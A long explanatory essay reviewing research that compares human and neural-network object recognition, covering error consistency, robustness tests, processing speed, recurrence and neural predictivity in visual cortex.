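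Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, collected new answers to all twelve kinds of image, with several people seeing every image. They also added sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue conflict pictures and photographs restyled as paintings. In total, 90 people gave 85,120 answers across 17 sets of images, which the researchers compared with the answers of 52 networks. Each image again appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask.

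The best networks now matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the 17 sets, mainly because they were trained on more data. The errors had changed much less, as four of the networks show.

| Network | Training images | Average accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | About 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
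| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |

Noisy Student was the most accurate of all 52 networks but agreed with people less than ResNet-50 did. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text from the web, agreed with them most. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues looked for the reason and found that neither retraining ResNet-50 on labels from CLIP nor training it with CLIP's own method increased its agreement with people. CLIP's advantage seems to have come from combining that method with a different design, the vision transformer, which compares patches from all over the image instead of sliding small filters across it.

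The averages combine two different patterns. On sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue conflict pictures and blurred images, people were still more accurate, and networks closer to human accuracy also made more human-like errors. On sketches, a few networks agreed more with people than with other networks. On the other twelve image sets, where the best networks had surpassed human accuracy, more accurate networks did not agree more with people.

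It is still uncertain why networks make such similar mistakes, but the evidence points to their training images. On line drawings, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.68 with VGG-16, a network of a different design trained on the same photographs, but only 0.10 with another ResNet-50 trained on restyled photographs. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, such as recognizing objects by texture. Different training data therefore probably matters more than a different design when someone uses one network to check another.

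Klein and colleagues later reanalysed these results by repeatedly drawing random samples of the answers and recalculating every score. The gap between people and networks remained, but many of the differences between individual networks did not, because the experiment had too few images to measure them precisely. Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 images per observer, hard enough that accuracy is around 75%.

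### ObjectNet and adversarial images

Distorted photographs are only one kind of distribution shift. For ObjectNet, a test from 2019, Barbu and colleagues had people photograph household objects turned at odd angles, in unexpected rooms and from unusual viewpoints. Networks that did well on ImageNet lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy. The objects were ordinary and the pictures were sharp, so the networks evidently relied on how people usually pose and place things in photographs.

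Adversarial images are deliberately altered to make a network give a wrong answer, often by pixel changes too small for a person to notice. The standard defence, adversarial training, includes such images in the training set. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested five versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of it. From the least adversarial training to the most, error consistency with people rose from 0.178 to 0.240, and the networks relied more on shape and less on texture. But average accuracy on the distorted images fell from 54.5% to 50.1%, and the networks did badly on pictures turned on their side. Training against one kind of unfamiliar image didn't make the networks resistant to other kinds, and it may have made them worse at recognising those.

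### Tests from 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the older distortion tests had become hard to interpret because networks were trained on enormous collections of web images, which include many blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. A good score might mean only that the network had seen such pictures before.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented six image distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of tiny unrelated pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third breaks it into bent vertical lines. Nineteen students gave 11,400 answers in a laboratory, with two and a half seconds to look at each image. The best networks did much better than the best student on three of the distortions, including stickers, and about as well on the other three. The students did better than every network, though, when the vertical-line distortion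 was most severe.

Since neither people nor networks could have had much practice with these distortions, this is good evidence that the old gap in robustness has closed for sorting distorted photographs into 16 categories. But error consistency between people and networks ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as in 2021. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks reached superhuman accuracy by using strategies that people don't, probably including clues from the background.

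Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2021 data in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* and found more mixed results. They objected that earlier studies had pooled mild and severe distortions, even though errors reveal nothing about strategy when an image is so blurred that everyone is guessing. So they sorted 65 combinations of distortion and strength by how far human accuracy had fallen, and left out those on which people did no better than chance.

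On mildly distorted images, CNNs made more human-like errors than vision transformers, even though the transformers were usually more accurate on clear images. On severely distorted images, the transformers' errors were more human-like, and under heavy blur or noise the CNNs' error consistency with people was close to zero. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, did well on both mild and severe distortions. Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers gave the same wrong answer. On mild distortions, several networks came close to the human level on this measure, but almost none did on error consistency. The vision-language models were versions of CLIP and a similar system called BLIP, both much smaller than the general-purpose models of 2026.

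### General-purpose models

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested some of the larger AI models of their time. They rendered 51 objects in 3D, both upright and at odd angles, on a plain background. People and machines chose between two names for each object. With unlimited time, people got 98.9% of the rotated objects right. Five networks trained for vision alone averaged 67.1% on these, though they were almost perfect on upright objects.

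Among the general-purpose models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% on rotated objects, OpenAI's GPT-4o 84.8% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5%. At least one model had therefore reached the human level on a test that specialised vision networks failed.

The specialised networks' mistakes suggest that they missed the overall structure of objects. They labelled a hospital stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs look like matches, while people could tell from its overall structure that it wasn't one. People who saw a jellyfish only briefly had trouble identifying it, since it could have been a lampshade, but the networks identified it, probably from the pattern on its surface. Even when people saw the images so briefly that they were only as accurate as the networks, the two groups failed on different images.

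Neural networks have also become better at describing whole scenes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compares older captioning systems with recent general-purpose models on two sets of images, one harder than the other. The older systems sometimes recognised important objects but left them out of the description, especially on the harder set. The recent models rarely did this on either set.

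Models still made some strange errors in early 2026. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) tested how well Claude, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 could read grids in which either text characters or plain squares marked the filled cells. The score was F1, which penalises both missed cells and false ones. All three models scored far lower with squares, by between 34 points (Gemini) and 54 points (Claude). Even on the emptiest grids, with at most a fifth of the cells filled, average scores with squares were 68% for Gemini, 44% for ChatGPT and 30% for Claude. A person would presumably find the squares no harder than the characters. The models seem to have relied on reading text to make up for a weaker sense of where things are. As in the sofa problem, a good score on one version of a task hid a dependence on something a person wouldn't need.

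### What the differences mean

Some researchers doubt that a difference in errors shows a difference in ability. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), by the psychologist Chaz Firestone, borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is a system's knowledge, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. A system with the relevant knowledge may still fail a test because of a superficial constraint. Firestone argues that researchers should put people and machines under the same constraints before concluding that one lacks an ability the other has.

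Vocabulary is one such constraint. Someone who can tell two breeds of sheepdog apart but doesn't know their names will fail an ImageNet question about them, though they would pass a test that asked only whether two photographs showed the same breed. For networks, the constraint may be resolution. The 2018 study of degraded images often showed people pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, while standard ImageNet networks take 224 by 224, about a quarter fewer pixels. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues removed people's advantage by cropping the images to the smaller size for both people and networks.

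CaffeNet's error on the sofa is harder to excuse. Khurshudov used a plain picture, and ImageNet has a category for couches, so neither poor resolution nor a missing category explains the error.

When a general-purpose model gives a wrong answer, it can be difficult to tell whether it failed to recognise the object or failed to follow the answer format. In the experiment by Ollikka and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus got 45.8% of the rotated objects right, slightly below what guessing would produce. It may not have been able to recognise them at all, but the scoring also counted any answer outside the two options as wrong, so some of its errors may have been due to format.

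Training makes the distinction even harder to draw. Li and colleagues further trained one network on more than 336,000 images with their six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered in stickers, and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. The distorted images evidently still contained enough information for a network of that design to learn the task. But it would be odd to call the original failure superficial, because the network was not capable of the task until it was trained on the same distortions used in the test.

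The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that critics examine the machine's score closely but rarely examine how they chose and scored the humans they compare it with. Buckner calls the resulting bias "anthropofabulation", which means judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence.

The complaint fits the 2015 exchange fairly well. The sceptic said a person would find the sofa obvious, but nobody had tested people on it at a glance. The complaint also fits the way researchers sometimes explain away human errors. People in the pose experiment got 98.0% of the upright objects right, slightly less than the specialised networks, and Ollikka and colleagues put the few errors down mostly to wrong keys and misunderstood words. They are probably right, since some participants said so. But a network can't report that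 it pressed the wrong key, so its errors are more likely to count as ignorance. A critic who excuses the person without the vocabulary, but treats a network's wrong label as proof that it can't see, is being generous to people in the same way.

Buckner's complaint applies much less to the studies of error consistency, because they compare networks with real people, who often disagree with one another. On the cue conflict pictures, the error consistency between two people was only 0.331. A network could have matched that with far from perfect agreement, but no network came close to 0.331.

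In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke and colleagues (2020) advise researchers to isolate the property they think explains a difference and to match the experimental conditions. Researchers should also establish whether a mechanism is necessary for a task or merely sufficient, check that a result holds for other images, and avoid reading human habits into a machine's behaviour.

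Their clearest example is the "recognition gap". In 2016 Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. They found that a tiny change at that point sharply reduced the number of people who recognised it. If 90% of people recognise one version of a picture and 20% recognise the next, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer vision systems on the same pictures. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features that the systems lack.

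The pictures, however, came from the exact point where human recognition collapses, so people were bound to show a large gap. When other researchers chose pictures from the point where a network's recognition collapses, the network had the larger gap and people had a small one. Funke and colleagues then repeated the search on a network with a procedure closer to the original and found a large gap there too, so the apparent difference between human and machine vision had come from the choice of pictures.

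The pose experiment raises the same suspicion, since Ollikka and colleagues chose almost half of the rotated images because a network called EfficientNet had misclassified them. The five specialised networks averaged 54.2% on those images and 80.0% on the rest, which EfficientNet had got right. The selection therefore made the networks look worse than they would have on a random set of angles. But people still beat the networks on the easier images, scoring nearly 100% against 82% for the best of the five, so the selection explains only part of the human lead.

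## What it means for a network to be faster than a person

How long people get to look also affects how they compare with networks. In the experiment by Ollikka and colleagues, people lost their lead over the specialised networks when the view was brief enough. The defender of the sofa classifier thought only the brief view was fair, because a network takes less time than the roughly 100 milliseconds people need at their fastest.

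"Faster" can mean a shorter wait for each answer (latency) or more answers per second (throughput). One could also count the sequential steps, or measure the computation or energy each answer uses. A system can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Latency, throughput and energy

Suppose a chip takes in 256 images together and returns all 256 labels after 100 milliseconds. Its latency is the same as that of a human glance, because every label takes the full 100 milliseconds to arrive. Its throughput is 2,560 images a second, which averages to about 0.4 milliseconds per image. That average is about 250 times shorter than the glance, but the chip can't label any single image that quickly.

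If the images come from one camera at 30 frames a second, the chip is much slower than a person. It takes 8.5 seconds to collect a batch of 256 frames, and the chip doesn't start on the first frame until it has them all. Engineers can shorten the wait by processing fewer images at once, but then part of the chip is idle and throughput falls. Full batches suit a company sorting a billion old photographs, but not a car approaching a pedestrian, which needs an answer about the current frame.

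Comparing energy use gives yet another result. If the chip draws 300 watts, a full batch uses 30 joules, or about 0.12 joules per image. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it uses 3 joules in 150 milliseconds, about 25 times as much as the chip uses per image. But this counts the whole brain's energy use towards one act of recognition, including the parts that control breathing and balance. A person who recognises a leopard in that time may also have noticed how far away it is and which way it is facing.

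The argument about human-level AI depends more on computation per answer than on latency. If a network does the visual cortex's job with far less computation, a machine with all the abilities of a brain might need less hardware than people assume. Low latency doesn't support that conclusion, because a chip can answer quickly by doing an enormous amount of computation in parallel.

### How long a glance takes

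Human reaction time includes much more than recognition. The retina turns light into nerve signals, the signals travel to the visual cortex, the brain chooses a response, and a command travels down the arm to move a finger. A network skips nearly all of these steps. Timing usually starts with the image already in memory and stops when the network outputs a label.

Thorpe, Fize and Marlot separated recognition from the response in *Speed of processing in the human visual system* (1996) by recording electrical activity from the scalp. They flashed unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked people to respond only if the photograph contained an animal. When there was no animal and people had to hold back, a distinctive signal appeared over the front of the brain about 150 milliseconds after the picture. By then the brain must have processed the picture enough to tell whether it contained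 an animal.

*Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture* (Potter, Wyble and colleagues, 2013) reviews work in which the fastest reliable responses by hand took a little under 300 milliseconds. About half of even a very fast reaction time like this comes after the brain has begun to distinguish the pictures. When people respond by moving their eyes towards a face instead, they can take as little as 100 milliseconds.

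The neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen puts the brain signals for recognition at 150 to 170 milliseconds in people, and the responses of IT neurons in monkeys at about 100 milliseconds or less. The defender's figure of 100 milliseconds is therefore reasonable, but at the low end for people. Macaques also respond faster in the animal task, with their fastest reliable responses at about 180 milliseconds, compared with 250 or more for people, though they are slightly less accurate. They are most likely faster because signals travel a shorter distance in their smaller brains.

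Potter and colleagues tested how briefly a picture could be shown and still convey a meaning. They used rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP), in which each picture immediately replaces the one before. Participants watched sequences of six photographs, each shown for 13, 27, 53 or 80 milliseconds, and said whether the sequence had included a picture matching a description such as "bear catching fish". Half of the 32 participants read the description before the sequence and half only afterwards. Both groups did better than chance at every speed, even 13 milliseconds. After correctly reporting that they had seen the target, participants chose it 73% of the time from two pictures that both fitted the description. When they had missed it, they chose correctly 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

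The picture was on the screen for 13 milliseconds, but the brain continued to process it afterwards, so this isn't the time it takes to recognise a picture. The experiment is more informative about throughput. At 80 milliseconds each, people saw 12.5 pictures a second, although the brain needs around 150 milliseconds to categorise one. The brain evidently starts on a new picture before it has finished with the last, much as a factory has several cars on the assembly line at once. However, the participants were only looking for a picture that matched one description, which takes far less time than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

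The result at 13 milliseconds may also depend on the pictures shown before and after the target. Maguire and Howe (2016), in *Failure to detect meaning in RSVP at 27 ms per picture*, pointed out that many of these pictures contained large plain areas, such as sky, which would do little to interrupt the brain's processing of the target. They repeated the experiment with photographs surrounding the target, and people again detected targets at better than chance at 13 milliseconds. When they replaced the surrounding photographs with dense patterns of coloured lines, they found that people could still detect targets at 53 and 80 milliseconds, but found no sign of detection at 27 or 13. Their analysis favoured pure guessing by odds of about 5 to 1 at 27 milliseconds and 12 to 1 at 13.

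### The hundred-step argument

Neurons take a few milliseconds to respond to their inputs, whereas electronic components switch in about a nanosecond, a million times faster. In the early 1980s the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that the slowness of neurons constrains theories of the mind. If a person makes a judgement in half a second and each neural step takes 5 milliseconds, there is time for only about 100 steps in a row.

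This was an argument against the usual way of writing AI programs. A conventional program carries out one small instruction after another, and *Computing with structured connectionist networks* notes that the best programs for such tasks needed millions of steps and were much less general than people. The brain can't be running a program like that. It must do many things at once, with much of its knowledge stored in the connections between neurons. Research on neural networks is called "connectionist" because of this idea.

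The limit for vision is even lower than 100 steps. If the brain can tell an animal from a landscape in 150 milliseconds, and each step takes 5 milliseconds, it has time for 30 steps, including those in the eye and on the way to the cortex. Maguire and Howe cite an estimate that each visual area responds about 10 milliseconds after the previous one, which would allow at most 15 areas in a row. *How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?* (Eberhardt, Cader and Serre, 2016) puts the number of processing stages in the ventral stream at around 10.

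The speed of human object recognition shows that some arrangement of about ten stages can recognise objects well if each stage is wide enough, so recognition at a glance doesn't require a long chain of reasoning. That speed doesn't show how wide the stages have to be or how to find the right connections.

A network can be faster than the brain without taking fewer steps. By 2016 some of the best image classifiers had 150 layers or more, about 15 times as many stages as the brain's ventral stream. If such a network returned its answer in 15 milliseconds, it would be ten times faster than the brain despite taking about 15 times as many steps. It would be faster only because its electronics complete each step more quickly.

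The same network can be slower or faster than a person depending on the hardware that runs it. If labelling an image takes a billion multiplications, a processor that does one per nanosecond takes a second, which is longer than a person would take. Graphics processors avoid this delay by doing thousands of multiplications at once.

The hundred-step limit applies only to quick judgements. Someone who works on a problem for an hour has time for 720,000 steps of 5 milliseconds, and can use the result of each thought in the next. A feedforward network takes the same number of steps for every input, however hard. So a network's success at a task that people do in half a second is weak evidence that it can do tasks that take people an hour.

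### Counting neurons

The defender also claimed that networks used around 1,000 times fewer neurons and synapses than people. This comparison requires a way to convert between artificial units and neurons, since they do different work. In a CNN, a unit adds up its weighted inputs once per image and passes on a fairly precise number. A neuron sends brief pulses at irregular intervals and has time for only a handful during a fast judgement. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* estimates that one neuron can pass another a few bits of information at most.

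If it takes 100 noisy neurons to convey a value as precisely as one artificial unit, a ratio of 1,000 neurons to one unit shrinks to 10. But a neuron may also do more than one unit's work, because its branches can combine signals in complicated ways before it fires. If it takes 100 units to imitate one neuron, the ratio grows to 100,000. Both effects could be real, and counting neurons and units doesn't show which is larger.

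A network's connections also have no fixed conversion rate to synapses. Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, built a recurrent CNN that processes an image repeatedly using the same connections. They also built an "unrolled" version that carries out the same sequence of operations in a single forward pass, with separate connections for each repetition. The two networks do the same amount of arithmetic, but the recurrent one has 28.9 million adjustable weights and the unrolled one has 212.7 million. If each weight counted as a synapse, the unrolled network would be about seven times larger.

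The brain is closer to a recurrent network than to a standard CNN, since it can use the same synapses many times during a single act of recognition. A standard CNN reuses its weights at different positions in the image. A ratio of synapses to weights therefore compares parts reused over time with parts reused across space.

### Whether a glance is a single forward pass

The defender's rule for a fair test assumes that a brief look confines the brain to one feedforward pass. Experimenters can hurry people by showing the picture briefly, following it with a mask, or setting a deadline for the answer. A short exposure limits only what reaches the eye, while a deadline limits the time for the whole response, including the hand movement.

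*A feedforward architecture accounts for rapid categorization* (Serre, Oliva and Poggio, 2007) provided some of the best evidence for the defender. Its model had about 10 million units in the alternating layers that Hubel and Wiesel's work suggested, with no feedback. Physiological data and unlabelled natural images determined every stage except the last, which learned from labelled pictures to tell animals from non-animals. Twenty-four people did the same task, seeing each picture for 20 milliseconds, then a blank screen for 30, then a mask for 80. They were right 80% of the time, and the model was right 82% of the time.

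People and the model also tended to find the same pictures difficult. The share of people who classified a picture as containing an animal correlated with the share of the model's runs that did so, with coefficients between 0.60 and 0.84 depending on the animals' distance. This agreement is more impressive because Serre and colleagues had not adjusted the model to fit the human answers.

When Serre and colleagues delayed the mask until more than 80 milliseconds after the picture appeared, people did better than the model. They estimated that feedback from higher areas begins to matter 40 to 60 milliseconds after the feedforward response, so they thought the early mask had blocked most of it. They left open whether feedback explained the human lead at longer delays. The lead was small, since people scored only about 5% below their best with the early mask. A single feedforward pass seems to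 account for most of people's accuracy in deciding whether a picture contains an animal.

The result also shows that we can conclude little when a model matches people on such a test. By 2007 a model of 10 million units had matched people answering in a hurry on a yes-or-no question about animals, where guessing scores 50%. The model still did badly when the animal was small and the background cluttered, and Serre and colleagues wrote that it couldn't account for everyday vision, which involves eye movements and influences from higher brain areas.

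Later networks were far more accurate than hurried people. Eberhardt and colleagues gave an animal task to 281 people online, showing each picture for 50 milliseconds without a mask, but in the main experiment people had to answer within 500 milliseconds. People averaged 77.4%, while the CNN VGG16 scored 95.0%, or 97.0% after extra training on the task. This strongly supports the defender's claim that people are less accurate than networks when hurried.

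The short deadline itself lowered people's accuracy. In a control experiment, they scored 74% with a half-second deadline and 84% with a full second, but two seconds brought no further improvement. The picture was still on screen for only 50 milliseconds, so the extra ten points came from having more time to process it or to press the right key.

The same experiment weakens the claim that the networks were doing what people do in a glance. Eberhardt and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer and compared its confidence with the share of people who got each picture right. Accuracy rose up to the top layer, but agreement with people peaked about 70% of the way up and then fell. Even at the peak, the correlation was 0.383, compared with 0.74 between groups of people. VGG16 did better than people on snakes, worms and camouflaged animals, but worse on typical pictures,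 such as a cat looking straight at the camera. One explanation is that the upper layers compute features more complex than any people use in their first half-second.

Kar and colleagues (2019) found that recurrence matters even for pictures that people and monkeys see for only 100 milliseconds, so the short exposure evidently didn't confine the monkeys to a single pass. For *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, they collected hundreds of "challenge" images that primates recognised but feedforward CNNs of the time did not, and matched them with control images that primates recognised equally well. They then recorded neurons in the monkeys' IT cortex, whose activity took about 30 milliseconds longer to reveal the object in challenge images than in controls. Feedforward CNNs predicted this later activity poorly, though very deep ones did better, as did shallower recurrent CNNs.

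A mask is a stronger restriction, but it may not remove all feedback. Potter and colleagues took 50 milliseconds as the minimum for a loop that passes through several levels of the visual system and back, but shorter loops are faster. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* (2014) cites evidence that feedback can affect the next area down within about 10 milliseconds, and suggests that such feedback may contribute even to ordinary recognition. A mask that arrives after 50 milliseconds could therefore block the long loops and leave the short ones working. Discussing their own results, Maguire and Howe doubted that any mask stops activity in V1 instantly, and pointed out that even if feedback has time to occur, recognition may not need it.

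More recent work makes it seem even less likely that the brain processes a glance in a purely feedforward way. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (2025) describes recognition as fast and largely bottom-up, but notes that every feedforward connection in the ventral stream has one or several other connections running alongside it. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* (2018) notes that the responses of IT neurons change over time even when the picture doesn't. Barrett and Miller (2026) go much further, arguing that the brain is already sending predictions towards the senses before a signal arrives, and that these predictions shape how the signal is processed from the start. If they are right, no mask could remove all feedback, because some of it comes before the picture appears.

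In Potter and colleagues' experiment, reading the description in advance improved detection considerably when each picture lasted 80 milliseconds, and not at all at 13. This fits the view that the first sweep can work without a specific expectation but benefits from one when there is more time. The experiment doesn't rule out the more general predictions that Barrett and Miller have in mind, since both groups knew they were about to see photographs of scenes.

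The defender had also guessed that hurried people would make mistakes like taking a leopard-print sofa for a leopard. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) offers some support. Elsayed and colleagues adapted a range of computer vision models to imitate the first stages of human vision, then made small changes to images that caused the models to misclassify them. The altered images also influenced the answers of people who had limited time, so people who only glance at an image share some of a network's weaknesses. But the effect on people was much weaker than the near-total failures that adversarial images can cause in networks, and Elsayed and colleagues selected images that fooled many models. Their result also doesn't show that anyone would make the sofa mistake with an unaltered picture.

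Showing people an image briefly and then masking it reduces feedback in the visual system but doesn't guarantee that there is none. Comparing a feedforward CNN with people under these conditions is useful for testing whether the network resembles the early part of human vision. It is less useful for testing whether a machine can see as well as a person, because feedback is also part of how people see.

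### Speed–accuracy curves

A single comparison at 100 milliseconds doesn't show how much the network and the person would each gain from more time. Suppose a network always takes 10 milliseconds and is right 80% of the time, while a person is right 60% of the time after a brief look and 98% after a long one. The network is faster if 80% is good enough. If the job requires 95%, only the person can do it, by taking a long look. To compare them, researchers need the whole speed–accuracy curve, which shows how accuracy changes with time.

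A standard feedforward CNN has only one point on such a curve, because it does the same amount of work on every image. The recurrent network that Spoerer and colleagues built can stop early or continue. After each repetition it assigns a probability to every category, and the researchers measure its uncertainty with a quantity called entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The network stops and answers when the entropy of its output probabilities falls below a chosen threshold. If it gives "leopard" and "jaguar" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives them 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy is about 0.29 bits. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, it would continue in the first case and answer in the second. A lower threshold makes the network slower and more accurate. At one setting, it answered quickly on about half the images and spent longer on the rest.

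Spoerer and colleagues compared a recurrent network with feedforward networks matched to it in number of weights. When the recurrent network ran to the end, it got 64.4% of ImageNet images right with a single guess, compared with 62.7% for the best of the feedforward networks. When they stopped it early enough to use the same average amount of arithmetic as a feedforward network, the two were about equally accurate. Recurrence therefore gave little advantage for the same amount of computation, but it let a single set of connections work at a range of speeds and become more accurate with more time.

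Spoerer and colleagues then asked whether the images that took the network longest also took people longest. Twenty people judged whether each of 96 pictures showed something animate. When trained on images chosen to resemble everyday experience, the recurrent network predicted their reaction times better than any of the feedforward networks did, including the unrolled one with the same sequence of operations. Other people's reaction times were still a significantly better predictor than the network's.

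Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2022), in *SATBench*, measured how human accuracy changes with response time on a larger scale. They showed ImageNet pictures to 148 people, who had to click on one of 16 categories when they heard a beep. The beep came 500, 900, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,500 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and the picture stayed on screen until the person answered. Accuracy rose from near chance (6.25%) at the shortest delay to about 75% at the longest. People did better still in practice trials without the time limit.

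Subramanian and colleagues' participants had to find the right button among sixteen and move a mouse to it, which takes several hundred milliseconds however quickly they see the picture. This mostly explains why they seemed barely able to recognise anything in half a second, although the brain signals in the 1996 study appeared after 150 milliseconds. Comparing their times directly with a network's would therefore count the time spent finding the button and moving the mouse as part of recognition.

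Subramanian and colleagues avoided this by comparing the shapes of the curves. They tested four kinds of network that can answer at different stages of their computation, and matched each network's five stages to the five human delays. The closest fit came from a "cascaded" network, in which later layers start work on partial results before earlier layers have finished. People lost accuracy at about the same rate whether pictures were clear, blurred or noisy, a pattern no network reproduced. However, the researchers chose how to match stages to delays, so the curves can't show how many milliseconds of human thought correspond to a given amount of computation.

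Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measured how difficult images are by how long people needed to see them. They showed people 4,771 pictures of household objects from ImageNet and ObjectNet and collected 200,382 answers. Each exposure lasted between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds and was followed by a mask, after which people had unlimited time to choose among 50 categories. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest exposure at which most people got it right.

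People could recognise the great majority of images at a glance, and Mayo and colleagues calculated that these easy images account for slightly under 90% of a typical score on these tests. ObjectNet had almost the same mix of easy and hard images for people as ImageNet, although networks do much worse on it.

The networks' accuracy fell steeply on images that needed longer viewing, while people's barely fell when they had 10 seconds to look. In a laboratory test with 12 participants, people were nearly perfect even on the hardest images. Versions of CLIP held up best among the networks. In most other families, larger networks did better on easy images but did not narrow the gap between ordinary and unusual photographs on the hard ones.

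Some of the human advantage follows from how minimum viewing time is defined. An image gets one only if most people recognise it at some exposure, so the comparison leaves out pictures that most people can't recognise even after 10 seconds. Mayo and colleagues set no such condition for the networks. They also cropped every picture around its object, which removed the work of finding it. But the networks' accuracy falls sharply from easy images to hard ones, which fits the evidence that difficult pictures need more processing. In a standard ResNet-50, the network learned later in training to classify the images that people found hard, and its predictions for them settled only in its deeper layers.

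These results partly support both sides of the 2015 exchange. People miss a lot at a glance and many of their correct answers depend on extra time, as the defender said, but that time makes an important difference to what they can do, as the sceptic said. A network that answers in a few milliseconds but can't make use of a few seconds lacks a part of human vision that matters most on unusual pictures.

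Brief exposures are also difficult to control outside a laboratory. When Mayo and colleagues showed pictures for 17 milliseconds, people at home were about twice as accurate as people in the laboratory. High-speed recordings suggested that many home monitors clear the screen slowly, which leaves the picture visible for about twice as long as intended. Online studies can therefore overstate how accurate people are after a brief exposure.

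### Machines that take longer

Since 2024, machines have also been able to gain accuracy by taking much more time. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem in writing before it answers, and OpenAI reported that its accuracy improved as it spent longer doing this. In April 2025 the company released models that could also crop, enlarge and rotate a picture while reasoning about it. These operations serve some of the same purposes as eye movements and second looks in people.

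Reasoning in text before answering removes the limit on sequential steps. A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, and each one requires another pass through all its layers. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning takes 100,000 steps in a row, many more than a person can take in a glance. But it also loses most of its advantage in latency. A person needs well under a second to see that a leopard-print sofa is a sofa, while a model that reasons first may take several seconds to give the same answer. The company running the model can still answer thousands of people at once, so its throughput is still far higher than any person's.

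The defender's rule against comparing a single pass through a CNN with a person who has unlimited time also applies to comparing a model that reasons for a minute with a person who sees the picture for 200 milliseconds. The conditions chosen for the comparison can determine whether the model or the person does better, as they did for several models when Kang and colleagues varied how people saw the images.

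## Whether networks and visual cortex compute the same things

An image classifier is supposed to be better evidence for human-level AI than a pocket calculator because it computes its answers in a similar way to the visual cortex. If it reaches the same answers as the ventral stream by a different method, its success is evidence only about labelling photographs, and the rest of the cortex could be far harder to replace.

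### How researchers measure the match

The usual measure is neural predictivity. Experimenters show a monkey hundreds or thousands of images while electrodes in its visual cortex record how strongly the neurons respond. They show each image many times and average the results, because a neuron's response to the same image varies. Then they run the same images through a network and save the output of every unit in one layer.

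Nobody knows which unit ought to correspond to which neuron, and there may be no one-to-one pairing. So the researchers fit a formula to each neuron:

predicted response = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the outputs of the layer's units for one image. A regression finds the constant b and the weights w that best reproduce the neuron's responses to most of the images. The researchers then use the formula to predict responses to the remaining images. The score would mean little without this test, because a layer can have thousands of units, and with that many weights a formula can fit a limited set of responses perfectly without generalizing to other images.

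Some of the variation in a neuron's responses is noise that no model could predict. Researchers estimate the amount of noise from repeated showings of the same image and leave it out of the score. If a formula accounts for 30% of all the variation, and only 60% is predictable, its score, called the explained variance, is 30/60, or 50%.

Brain-Score, a public leaderboard, ranks networks in this way on several brain areas. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) describes its tests. One test for IT uses 2,560 images and 168 electrodes, and fits the formula on 90% of the images at a time. The V1 and V2 tests use only 315 pictures of textures. The scores are correlations, which look higher than shares of variance. A correlation of 0.7 means that the formula explains 0.7², or 49%, of the variance.

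Researchers also decide which neurons to count. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) used recordings from two macaques that had seen 22,248 images, and kept only the 298 of 576 IT recording channels that responded reliably enough to repeated images. Excluding the others is sensible because no model can predict noise, but the resulting score describes only about half of the channels.

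### The early studies

The study the defender cited, by Cadieu and colleagues, used 1,960 pictures. Each showed one of 49 computer-modelled objects, from seven categories such as cars, fruits and faces, at a random size, position and angle on an unrelated background. Two macaques saw each picture for 100 milliseconds, 47 times in all. The researchers counted nerve pulses at 168 sites in IT from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Each site picked up pulses from several neurons.

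A network has thousands of units and no noise, so comparing it directly with a few electrodes would favor the network. Cadieu and colleagues therefore took 80 sites from IT and 80 features from each network, and added noise to the features to match the recordings. They then tested how accurately classifiers of increasing complexity could recover an object's category from each set. A 2013 network by Zeiler and Fergus matched IT at every level of classifier complexity. It did better than IT when compared with recordings of single neurons, which were noisier.

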